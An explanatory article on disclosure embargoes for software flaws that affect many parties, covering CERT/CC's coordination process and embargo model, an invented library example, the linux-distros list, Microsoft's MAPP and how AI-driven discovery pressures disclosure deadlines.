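# Disclosure Embargoes for AI-Discovered Flaws That Affect Many Parties

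## What is a disclosure embargo, and when does a flaw need one?

A disclosure embargo is an agreement to keep the details of a security flaw private until a set date or event. It gives the people who can fix the flaw time to write a fix, test it and prepare to release it, ideally before attackers learn of the flaw. Embargoes are part of a wider practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and the details are published later on an agreed schedule.

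In most cases, only good faith holds a disclosure embargo together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, calls an embargo "an informal agreement among peer CVD [coordinated vulnerability disclosure] case Participants" in *Embargo Principles*. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract and can carry penalties, an embargo allows participants to leave at any time, for any reason. A participant that leaves mainly risks its reputation, and the others may exclude it from the next case. CERT/CC recommends that an embargo end at an unambiguous date and time, a few days to a few months away, and include no more people than the repair requires.

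### One flaw from discovery to installation

Libsatchel, an invented example, is a small open-source library (code that other programs reuse) that unpacks compressed files. Its maintainers are three volunteers. Several Linux distributions (organisations that bundle Linux with thousands of other programs into an installable system) ship it. A cloud company runs it behind a file-upload service, and a manufacturer copied it into a home router's software six years ago and has not looked at it since. The project is called upstream, and everyone who packages, embeds or runs its code is downstream.

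Suppose a researcher (the finder) discovers that a malformed archive lets its sender run commands on the machine that opens it. She looks up the project's security policy and sends the maintainers a private report. It lists the versions she believes are vulnerable and includes a proof of concept, which is code or a demonstration showing that the flaw can be exploited. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends acknowledging such a report within a day or two, before anyone has assessed it. The maintainers then reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it were an ordinary bug, they would ask her to file it publicly, and the secrecy would end.

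Because the flaw is a vulnerability, the finder and the maintainers agree on a date to disclose it. The finder offers 90 days, and the maintainers think they need 40. The embargo begins when both accept a date. The maintainers write the fix in a private copy of the code, because anyone watching the public copy could read the change and find the vulnerability. The finder helps them test the fix.

Meanwhile one of the maintainers requests a CVE ID, a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign IDs within a stated scope, issues the number. More than 500 organisations held that role by May 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Since November 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has recruited and trained the authorities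 under its European mandate. If no authority covers the project, the maintainers can ask MITRE, the non-profit that manages CVE administration and acts as the authority of last resort. MITRE also accepts requests from the finder when the supplier refuses to request an ID or cannot be reached. MITRE does not take over the coordination, and it does not publish a record until the essential details are public.

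Until then the ID has no description, a state called RESERVED in *Vulnerability Status* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The numbering does not always go smoothly. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, had several finders and for a time two CVE IDs, as CERT/CC recounts in *Multiparty CVD*.

About two weeks before release, the maintainers write to the distributions and the cloud company, all of which had asked to be on the project's embargo list. The embargo group is everyone who now has the private details. OpenSSF suggests giving one to 30 working days of warning, depending on how severe the flaw is and how long the recipients need. The notice includes the CVE ID, the affected versions, how the patch will arrive and the publication date. The recipients build and test their packages but do not ship them. The router manufacturer gets no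 notice because it never asked for one and the maintainers don't know its copy exists.

On day 40, a Tuesday, the maintainers publish the fixed version with an advisory. (OpenSSF prefers the early part of the week, away from holidays, so that people can update during working hours.) The numbering authority publishes the CVE record and the distributions release their packages the same day. This ends the embargo, but systems remain vulnerable until the deployers, the people who run the software, install the update. The cloud company, which is both vendor and deployer in CERT/CC's terms, finishes within hours. Some administrators take weeks. The router manufacturer reads about the flaw in the news and starts work on a fix that morning, but many of its customers will never install it.

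### What the secrecy buys, and what it costs

The embargo allows time to prepare, so that on day 40 the distributions' users can install a tested fix just as most attackers begin to study the flaw. According to OpenSSF, distributors and service providers get advance notice because other people depend on systems they control, not as a favour to prominent customers or a way to avoid bad press. They can also catch a broken patch before it reaches everyone.

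For the 40 days of the embargo, everybody who runs Libsatchel has a vulnerability they don't know about, so they cannot switch off the affected feature or look for signs of intrusion. If an attacker finds the flaw on day 12, the secrecy protects the attacker too. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* treats the early end of some embargoes as unavoidable because other people can find the same flaw and may not cooperate, participants leak, and attackers do their own research. It is hard to measure how often a second party finds a given flaw, but no plan can assume that it never happens.

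Private work is also slow. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) describes the difficulties for volunteer maintainers, who cannot use the public repository and so lose their automated tests, cannot ask the community for a review, and must remember who knows which details of which bug. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgot a step. Bressers argues for fewer embargoes, but OpenSSF, which favours coordinated disclosure, accepts much of the technical complaint, acknowledging that a fix few people have seen may not solve the problem or may cause a new one.

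Each additional recipient also adds risk. CERT/CC names the number of people involved and the length of the embargo as the two main causes of embargo failure. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, does not share its reports with affected third parties by default. It had seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

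### Who decides when the public learns

Under full disclosure the finder publishes everything, often with a proof of concept, and sometimes without telling the vendor first. The case for it, as CERT/CC sets it out in *Disclosure Choices*, is that customers learn the full extent of the problem, can defend themselves and can demand a repair, while other researchers can check the claim. The price is that attackers learn it all on the same day, possibly with no fix in existence. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* keeps it as a last resort for urgent cases in which a project does not respond. (GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source code.)

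Vendor-controlled disclosure lets the company or project that must fix a flaw decide when to publish it. The reasoning is that publishing before the fix needlessly endangers users. Project Zero's researchers worked this way for over a decade before the team was formed, and found that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Without a deadline, a vendor can keep putting other work first. Project Zero called this arrangement coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but that term now usually implies a shared decision.

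In coordinated disclosure, the finder and vendor negotiate the disclosure date, sometimes with help from a coordinator, a neutral body such as CERT/CC that brings the parties together and manages the schedule. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes this from "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder sets the timetable and the vendor must adapt to it, though many people use the two names interchangeably. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* describes the ideal outcome as a fix reaching all consumers at once, with no group bearing more risk than another. Practice can fall far short of this, as it does for the router owners in the Libsatchel example.

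Embargoes usually last at most 90 days from the report. GitHub calls 90 days the industry standard, and OpenSSF describes it as the longest default among the groups it lists. CERT/CC's default is 45 days. The best-known version is Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch and publishes the details 30 days after the patch. If the vendor patches a flaw on day 47, for example, the details become public on day 77. If day 90 passes without a patch, Project Zero publishes the details anyway, unless the vendor can release a patch within another 14 days. If there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

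Deadlines do seem to push vendors to fix flaws. By July 2025 Project Zero counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and had published only 95 without a patch, so vendors had fixed about 95.5% in time. Some of that success may delay fixes for flaws that other people report, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. A volunteer project that hears from an unknown finder is in a different position, and OpenSSF repeats CERT/CC's advice to treat any declared deadline as a starting point for negotiation.

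Whether 90 days still makes sense is now in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that AI has effectively killed the policy. Google Project Zero still uses it. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with deadlines 90 days later, on January 28, 2027.

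### Why shared code is harder

A company that finds a hole in its own web service can often repair it on its own servers and tell customers afterwards. Libsatchel's maintainers can't do this, because after they release a fix, the makers of downstream products still have to add it to those products. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Users still have the flaw until the fix reaches the products they use.

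Some of the steps are hard to find. A vendor may have pasted the library into its own code under another name, and no register records who did so. CERT/CC admits that a coordinator is "almost guaranteed" either to miss some downstream vendor or to have some vendors ready while others catch up. Old versions add to the work, because many products stay on a release that the maintainers no longer update, and the new fix may not work on it. Recent flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, show the scale this can reach. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Wiz, reports flaws that the researchers credited AI with uncovering, at least one of which affected every PHP version of the past decade.

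Fixes also reach users at very different speeds. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) explains that online services can often update most customers quickly, while traditional software stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch, and an embedded device may need new firmware or even physical replacement. A fix for a library inside Android phones might have to pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, then to the network carrier, and only then to the owner. Each handover lowers the chance that the fix arrives promptly, or at all.

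These differences matter more because a fix cannot be kept secret. Attackers compare the old code with the new and work out what the change was for, even when the maintainers describe it vaguely or ship it only in compiled form. Project Zero therefore regards a public source patch as usually equivalent to disclosure. The first party to publish a fix, whether upstream or a fast downstream vendor, exposes everyone who is not ready. This is the main reason to add an embargo among many parties to the ordinary privacy between a finder and a project. Sometimes, though, attacks begin before a patch is released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts in the PHP case came on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity followed soon after their release.

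### When the secrecy is worth having

Libsatchel's flaw is a good candidate for an embargo because it is serious, attackers do not appear to know of it, and the distributions can make good use of two weeks' notice. The case weakens if any one of these conditions is missing. OpenSSF sees no advantage in privacy once a flaw is publicly known and widely exploited, and it considers advance notice probably unnecessary for a project without a significant ecosystem of vendors. If providers could roll out the patch in an hour, telling them early would mostly add people who might leak the flaw.

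AI discovery changes the decision to embargo a flaw in several ways. Flaws now take little effort to find but still take a lot to repair. Bressers estimates that a few hundred new CVEs appear each day, whereas the custom of embargoing nearly everything dates from a time when there were a few hundred a year. People using similar models can find the same flaw within days of one another, and those models also make it faster to turn a patch, or a rumour of one, into an attack.

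## How do CERT/CC and other coordinators handle a flaw with many vendors?

Someone who finds a flaw in shared code may have to reach dozens of companies over which she has no authority. She can hand that work to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors. CISA also coordinates cases itself, with support from a team at Idaho National Laboratory. According to Bean's *Insights into the CVD Process* (2026), the team's analysts put vendors and researchers in touch and help them correspond. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and foreign partners told software makers that an outside coordinator can supplement or replace an in-house disclosure programme, according to a water-industry bulletin, WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

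### A case at CERT/CC, step by step

Suppose the maintainers of Libsatchel, the invented library, never answer the finder's email, and she turns to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the product and version she tested, a description of the flaw, the conditions an attacker needs, what the attacker gains, and the tools or techniques involved. She may use a pseudonym. Unless she asks it not to, CERT/CC gives her contact details to the vendors and credits her in whatever it publishes.

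An analyst then tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. CERT/CC declines some valid reports because it considers the flaw minor or lacks the time. It tells the reporter when it declines and recommends contacting the vendor directly. According to Bean, CISA's analysts also search existing CVE IDs and old cases to check that a report is new. In August 2026, CISA added a tool called Gold Eagle that validates incoming reports and removes duplicates before they become cases, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering US government contracting.

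CERT/CC next looks for the affected vendors. If Libsatchel's maintainers reply, CERT/CC works with them on the patch and helps notify the companies downstream. If they don't, it tries to alert the downstream vendors before the disclosure date, sends the maintainers a reminder and publishes anyway. The distributions may then have to write their own fix.

The first list of vendors is usually too short. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews several large-scale disclosures, which it defines as those with five or more vendors. For KRACK, a 2017 attack on the encryption that protects Wi-Fi, the number of vendors grew from at least six to 84. For Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious changes in source code, it grew from 13 to 19.

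CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it tell a fairly wide group about a flaw before the public. The group can include community experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk, and vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. This is in tension with CERT/CC's own principle that an embargo group should be as small as the repair allows. But a vendor often can't tell whether its products have the flaw until someone describes it.

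The vendors and the finder work together in one shared space on VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform developed by CERT/CC and in use since 2020. CERT/CC compares this arrangement to a "bus topology", a network in which many machines share a single line, and expects it to speed up communication and reduce the coordinator's moderating work. However, one careless participant can expose the whole discussion.

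French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that CISA launched its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026, to replace the original VINCE. Since November 17, CISA has required all reports meant for it to go through VINCE-NT. CERT/CC still accepts contact through the old portal, so a finder now has to know which of the two organisations she wants to act.

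Where possible, CERT/CC and the upstream vendor give the patch privately to downstream vendors before publication. CERT/CC assigns the CVE ID itself if no affected vendor is a numbering authority, if the vendor declines, or if the case is urgent and nobody is sure which of several vendors should assign it.

One to two weeks before the publication date, CERT/CC sends the vendors and the reporter a draft of its advisory, called a vulnerability note, for comment. A vendor that disputes the assessment can have its own statement included. On the publication date, CERT/CC publishes the note, and the vendor and the finder usually publish their own advisories. A recent example, CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 16, 2026), covers several archive tools, packaging systems and other programs that made the same mistake in comparing file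 names on Apple computers. The mistake was not in a shared library, so no single upstream fix could have protected them all.

CERT/CC has the final say over its own note and when to publish it. A finder who reports a flaw to CERT/CC accepts its policy by default, but still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

### The 45-day default

CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Its guidance for reporters instead counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor, which can be a little later. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule in almost the same words on a security mailing list, effective October 9 of that year.

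CERT/CC is likely to publish earlier than usual if the threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw, and later if fixing the flaw requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It also negotiates with vendors and promises to make a good-faith effort to warn them before it publishes.

CERT/CC argues that a deadline shorter than 45 days would not produce patches any faster, because large organisations already struggle to meet the current one, and that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may harm the public. It also opposes waiting indefinitely for a fix, because finders who see no prospect of publication often feel forced to go public themselves to pressure the vendor. The argument against a shorter deadline depends on attackers being unaware of the flaw, which AI-assisted rediscovery makes harder to assume.

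### What each party is expected to do

The main international guidance is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, written by the vulnerability coordination special interest group of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. As Chen and van der Ham-de Vos describe them, the guidelines present scenarios and the difficulties and consequences of each for finders, vendors, defenders and users. Defenders, who protect running systems, are easy to forget when negotiating patches. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos add that VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, can prevent many of the mistakes FIRST identified.

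A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2022) also covers flaws that affect many vendors. It divides vendors into coordinating, mitigating and dependent ones, and its first stage, preparation, comes before anyone has received a vulnerability report.

CERT/CC gives its advice in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and in its later work on embargoes. The finder starts in the stronger position because she decides who hears about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* allows her to withhold the report until the recipient accepts an embargo, but encourages her to try again if the first attempt to agree on one fails.

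An upstream vendor should publish its default embargo period so that finders know what to expect. It should accept the finder's proposed date and then ask for more time, since refusing could leave it with no embargo. It should answer promptly, because the finder may treat silence as a refusal. After a refusal, no one is obliged to keep the flaw secret, and the finder may publish at once. CERT/CC wrote this rule to stop vendors from ignoring a proposal while expecting the finder to keep quiet.

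Downstream vendors normally join after the embargo date has been set. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* advises against sending a vendor the report until it has accepted that date. The vendor can ask for a different date afterwards. This is a little unfair to vendors who join late, because they must agree to a deadline before learning how much work it involves, but otherwise the date would have to be renegotiated each time a vendor joined.

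Participants should settle embargo terms by consensus. If they can't, they may appoint a case lead, often a third-party coordinator, to resolve the dispute. Some companies refuse to tell anyone who can't help write the fix, which excludes coordinators. CERT/CC accepts this in simple cases, where a vendor already knows its downstream customers, but objects when a flaw crosses industries, affects critical infrastructure or requires outside expertise. CERT/CC has an interest here because it was left out of the embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. Still, a group made up only of vendors has nobody whose job is to check whether an affected party has been left out.

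### The embargo as a formal process

CERT/CC has tried to write these customs down precisely enough for software to follow them. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, set out the first full version of a protocol for multi-party cases. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* still carries a warning that Vultron is not ready for production use. For now, the protocol is useful as a careful account of how a case should run.

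In CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model*, a case is always in one of five states, and four actions (propose, accept, reject and terminate) move it between them. The state applies to the whole case, so two vendors can't be under different embargoes for the same flaw.

| State | Meaning | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | No embargo exists | Someone proposes a date |
| Proposed | A date awaits an answer | Acceptance makes the embargo active; rejection returns the case to none |
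| Active | The group has agreed to stay silent until a date | Someone proposes a change, or the embargo ends |
| Under revision | The old date holds while the group considers a new one | Either answer makes the embargo active again, with the new date or the old; the embargo can also end |
| Ended | The restriction is over | None |

Any participant may propose an embargo or a change to one. Nobody should propose a new embargo once the flaw is public, an exploit is publicly available, or there is evidence of attacks. If a fix is ready but not yet released, CERT/CC allows only a brief embargo, to prepare for publication or installation.

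The model's most useful feature is that an embargo stays in force while the parties discuss a revision. A vendor can ask for another month without putting the existing date at risk, and the finder can refuse without ending the embargo. CERT/CC therefore prefers that parties accept an embargo quickly and then ask for more time, rather than spend a long time trading offers and refusals while no embargo is in place.

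The same reasoning settles conflicts over dates. CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* treats an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. Suppose one party will stay silent for four days and another for seven. Write 1 for each day a party is willing and 0 for each day it is not:

- First party: [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]
- Second party: [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]
- Both willing: [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]

Both parties are willing to accept a four-day embargo. In general, parties who want *n* and *m* days already agree on the first min(*n*, *m*) days and disagree only about the rest. So they should accept the shorter period at once and use that time to negotiate an extension.

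### Three vendors, three dates

Suppose CERT/CC is coordinating the Libsatchel flaw and three vendors propose different publication dates. The cloud company can patch its servers quickly and wants to publish on day 14. A Linux distribution wants day 30. The router manufacturer has to build and test new firmware and asks for day 75.

All three proposals are open, so the case is in the proposed state. Under CERT/CC's rule, the group accepts the earliest date, and the embargo becomes active, set to end on day 14. The group then considers the other two dates as proposed revisions, earliest first.

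The group first considers day 30, and the cloud company agrees because many of its customers run the distribution's packages on their rented machines. The group then compares day 30 with day 75, which the cloud company and the finder refuse because every other user would be exposed for another 45 days. The process ends at the first refusal, so day 30 replaces day 14 as the end of the embargo. If the group had not decided by day 14, the embargo would have expired.

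On day 20 the router manufacturer has firmware that works in the laboratory and asks to revise the embargo again, moving publication from day 30 to day 40. If the others agree, they all wait. If they refuse, the manufacturer's customers will have no fix for at least ten days after the details are public. During that time, the manufacturer can only tell them how to reduce the risk.

A fourth vendor has a policy of publishing everything it learns within seven days. The group could ask it for an exception or leave it out. CERT/CC also suggests delaying the notice until the vendor's policy fits the embargo, which here means telling it on day 23. A vendor that usually keeps long embargoes should be told as early as possible, even if the group won't extend the date for it.

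The procedure assumes that a party who rejects one date would also reject every later date. This is usually true of a finder who is impatient to publish, but a vendor might reject a date in a holiday week and accept the following Tuesday. A sensible case lead would therefore ask why a party rejected a date before closing the list.

The outcome also depends on who takes part. The date moved from day 14 to day 30 because the cloud company agreed to the change, which no rule required it to do. The method guarantees everyone some secrecy, but it does not guarantee enough time for the slowest vendor.

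### When an embargo should end early

CERT/CC sorts the reasons for ending an embargo by how much choice they leave the participants. The embargo must end immediately if information about the flaw, including working exploit code, becomes public. It should end if there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw or have code to do so. If attackers appear to know only the technical details, the participants may end it but can reasonably decide to continue.

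The group may also publish early because enough vendors are ready. CERT/CC has no formula for "enough", but it suggests comparing the market share of vendors that have a fix with that of vendors that do not, and considering how fixes reach the people who install them and the possible effect on critical infrastructure or public safety. In the Libsatchel case, a cloud company and a distribution that were ready on day 25 might reasonably publish without the router manufacturer, though the decision would be harder if the routers were in hospitals.

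When one member leaves an embargo, it continues for the others. CERT/CC asks the departing member whether it will keep the case secret, and tells the rest to stop sending it information about the case. If the member leaves on hostile terms, the group will probably have to end the embargo, according to CERT/CC's *A Vultron Protocol Case Object*. Ending an embargo removes the reason not to publish, but does not oblige anyone to do so.

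Publication is still usually the right response to an attack. When attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw, the CERT Guide says to consider telling the public what is known as soon as possible, even if no patch exists, and preferably with instructions for limiting the damage. After a leak, CERT/CC wants vendors to speed up the repair and notes that even a short acknowledgement helps the people who run the software decide what to do.

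CERT/CC recommends against punishing perceived leakers, but the Vultron rules allow participants to refuse future cases with parties that have a history of breaking embargoes. The two positions are compatible if "history" means a pattern, since a single leak often has an innocent cause and a group may suspect the wrong member. Neither document specifies how many violations count as a history, so each group has to judge for itself.

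### When the report stops at the coordinator

All of these rules assume that a coordinator passes reports on. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij found in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) that this did not always happen in the Netherlands. They had discovered that some web hosting companies let any customer send email in another customer's name, and that the forged emails passed the standard checks on a sender's identity. The weakness affected 114 of the 342 Dutch municipalities and six of the 12 ministries. Only one of the hosting companies they tested changed its configuration, so the researchers contacted the affected organisations, through a response team wherever one covered them.

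The Dutch national team confirmed the problem but said it did "not consider this a security problem" and would not follow up. IBD, the team that serves the municipalities, promised to contact them but had not emailed any of them three and a half months later. The researchers then wrote to the organisations themselves. Some of those under the national team thanked the researchers and fixed the problem, and 37 emails to municipalities brought 16 replies. In Belgium, the national team did not answer, and 48 emails to provinces and municipalities brought one reply in six months and no action.

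The researchers tested direct contact more thoroughly in a second round. In February 2023 they wrote to 89 Dutch municipalities that used service-desk software from a supplier with the same weakness, then tracked them for at least 90 days. They used freedom-of-information requests to find out which had a disclosure policy. One municipality had since ceased to exist, and 44 of the remaining 88 had a policy. Just under 40% of the municipalities with a policy fixed the problem, compared with fewer than 30% of those without one.

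Van Hove and colleagues call the coordinators' behaviour implicit gatekeeping, and note that filtering reports is not part of the coordinator's role in ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on disclosure. Their evidence comes from a single weakness, of a kind that many security teams dismiss as a configuration error, and did not involve a multi-vendor embargo. The national team may have made a defensible judgement about severity. Still, the study shows that some organisations wanted to act on information that their coordinator had kept from them. Bypassing the coordinator does not reliably get a flaw fixed either, since most municipalities in the second round left the problem unfixed even after a direct warning.

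The researchers recommend that response teams publish which kinds of report they do and don't forward, and that their members also consider offering a direct route for reports. CERT/CC already does something similar. It states that it may decline a case, and when it does, it tells the reporter and refers them to the vendor. The reporter can then try elsewhere instead of waiting, possibly for months, on a promise like IBD's.

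European law now gives coordinators firmer duties. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires every member state to designate one of its response teams as a coordinator. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) lists the team's tasks as identifying and contacting the organisations concerned, assisting the people who report flaws, and negotiating disclosure dates when a flaw affects several parties. The team must also follow up reports diligently and protect the reporter's anonymity, as quoted in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026). Months of silence after a promise would be hard to reconcile with the duty to follow up, but a team that examines a report and decides it is not a security problem could still argue that it had met that duty.

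## Which groups share flaw details before the public is told?

CERT/CC puts together a new group for each case, while other groups are permanent. With a permanent group, a finder or vendor sends the details to one address, and a fixed set of members receives them under rules they accepted when they joined. This saves days of searching and negotiating, but one careless or dishonest member can expose many flaws.

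The groups differ most in what their members can do with the details. A Linux distribution that learns of the Libsatchel flaw early can build a corrected package. A hospital can only switch off the feature or watch its network for attacks. Since every extra recipient adds risk, hospitals are better served by a warning on release day, or sooner if attacks have begun. Security software companies fall in between, because they cannot repair Libsatchel but can write a detection rule that protects many customers until they install the fix.

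### How far a message may travel

Many of these groups mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of five labels that show who else may see the information. FIRST maintains the protocol. Serbia's Office for IT and eGovernment publishes short definitions of all five labels, and *Traffic Light Protocol*, from the energy company Enel's response team, Enel CERT, defines the strictest one more fully.

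| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the meeting or conversation where the sender disclosed it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label. A recipient who thinks the information should be shared more widely must first ask the sender, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The labels are a convention with no penalty of their own, so any sanction must come from the group's rules or a contract.

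TLP:AMBER only loosely limits who can learn of an unpatched flaw. If the Libsatchel maintainers sent their notice as TLP:AMBER, the cloud company could tell every customer that runs the library, since each arguably needs to know. During the move to the current version of the protocol, Brazil's national response team, CERT.br (2022), reported that FIRST's working group still had to document how to keep AMBER from being treated as GREEN in practice. CISA adopted that version on November 1, 2022.

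### Linux distributions: the linux-distros list

The Openwall project hosts the linux-distros mailing list, which carries private flaw reports to organisations that package open-source software. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 members, including Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu, and the Linux teams at Amazon and Microsoft. A second list, distros, adds FreeBSD, NetBSD, OmniOS and Oracle Solaris for flaws that affect more than Linux.

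To join the list, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and a public record of at least a year of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A distribution that only rebuilds another's packages has to explain how early notice would let it release sooner. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing outside participant in the public oss-security mailing list, must vouch for the applicant, and the members discuss the request in public. The ten-day test makes sense because a distribution that takes months to ship a fix gains little from two weeks' notice. That does not settle whether the conditions are fair to others who depend on the code. Libsatchel's router manufacturer, for example, could not join because it sells a device and does not maintain a distribution.

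A reporter must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away, and preferably less than seven. Openwall asks reporters to consider telling the upstream project first, so that a fix is ready for the distributions to apply. For flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, reporters must do this and wait for the fix before writing to the list. The fix is therefore developed before the 14 days begin, and the 14 days cover packaging and testing. Libsatchel's 40-day embargo fits this pattern, because the maintainers worked alone until about two weeks before release.

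Low-severity flaws, and most flaws whose fix is already in a public repository, should go straight to oss-security instead of to the list. When an embargo ends, the reporter must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix the flaw too. The reporter can wait up to 30 more days to post exploit code that is not essential to the description.

Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the servers that those users' security depends on. They may not tell the rest of their company or their customers, which makes the rule stricter than AMBER+STRICT. They also may not ship an unexplained fix early. Each member is expected to do some of the work. As of Openwall's July 2025 update to the page, Red Hat led on developing fixes, Amazon watched public channels for leaks, and Gentoo kept track of dates.

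A member that leaks must immediately tell the reporter and the list, then investigate and report how far the information spread and what the member will change. The rules do not make expulsion automatic, which fits CERT/CC's advice against punishing leakers and makes a member more likely to admit a leak while the others can still move the release date up.

Openwall also publishes embargo lengths. Members received 139 private reports between January and October 2026, with an average embargo of 8.62 days and a median of 6.73, so more than half met the seven-day preference. Nine lasted more than 15 days, but the figures measure the time until someone posts to oss-security, and at least two of those nine flaws were already public elsewhere. The longest embargo, at almost 58 days, began with a request for 90 days and ended when someone called the report "AI slop" in a public post. A kernel flaw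 named Dirty Frag was meant to stay private for five days in May but became public after about four hours. The embargo on October's PHP flaws lasted two days on the list, one fewer than planned.

Some projects struggle to give distributions advance notice. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) whether embargoes on AI-found flaws still served a purpose. The next day Stanley added that the large number of reports was causing more accidental disclosures before distributions had enough warning. A 14-day limit cannot help when details leak upstream before the list receives them.

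### Security companies: Microsoft's MAPP

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security software companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can update their protections. Microsoft writes the fix itself. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), the programme was 17 years old and had about 100 partners, which received technical details up to five days before publication. Some members also received proof-of-concept code. This code lets them check that their products block the attack, but it is also the most useful thing a leaker could pass on.

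Membership in MAPP depends on a contract that forbids taking part in attacks. Microsoft spokesperson David Cuddy said the company continuously reviews members and suspends or removes any that break the contract, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech Technologies for disclosing a proof of concept without permission. It later removed another Chinese company, Qihoo 360, after the US government put it on a trade blacklist, so that removal is not evidence of a leak. TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China* reports that MAPP also came under suspicion during the 2021 attacks on Exchange mail servers, but this is a vendor's blog post and weaker evidence.

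The suspected leak with the most public detail involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in 2025. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw in May at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft released its first patch in July, so the earliest notice came at least a week before the patch, longer than the usual five days. Microsoft dated the first attacks to July 7, the day of the last notice. The security company Eye Security later counted more than 400 compromised systems.

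The timing suggests that a member may have leaked the details, but does not prove it. People outside MAPP had known of the flaw since May, and attackers could also have found it themselves. Microsoft investigated and then changed the rules without publicly blaming any member. The new limits apply to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those countries include China, where about a dozen members are based.

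Microsoft no longer gives proof-of-concept code to Chinese companies in its Active Protections Program (MAPP). They receive a general written description when Microsoft releases the patch. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) describes this as a way to curb leaks while keeping MAPP useful to defenders. The affected members lose most of the program's benefit, because they can now start protecting their customers only on the day attackers can start studying the patch. Any of the remaining members could still leak the full details.

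### Industries: the ISACs

An information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) serves a single industry, such as banking, electricity or hospitals, or a particular kind of public body. Members report attacks they have seen, and the centre passes on warnings, signs of intrusion and advice on defence. Each centre decides whom to admit and writes its own confidentiality terms, often using Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels, so a member that leaks usually risks losing access to later warnings.

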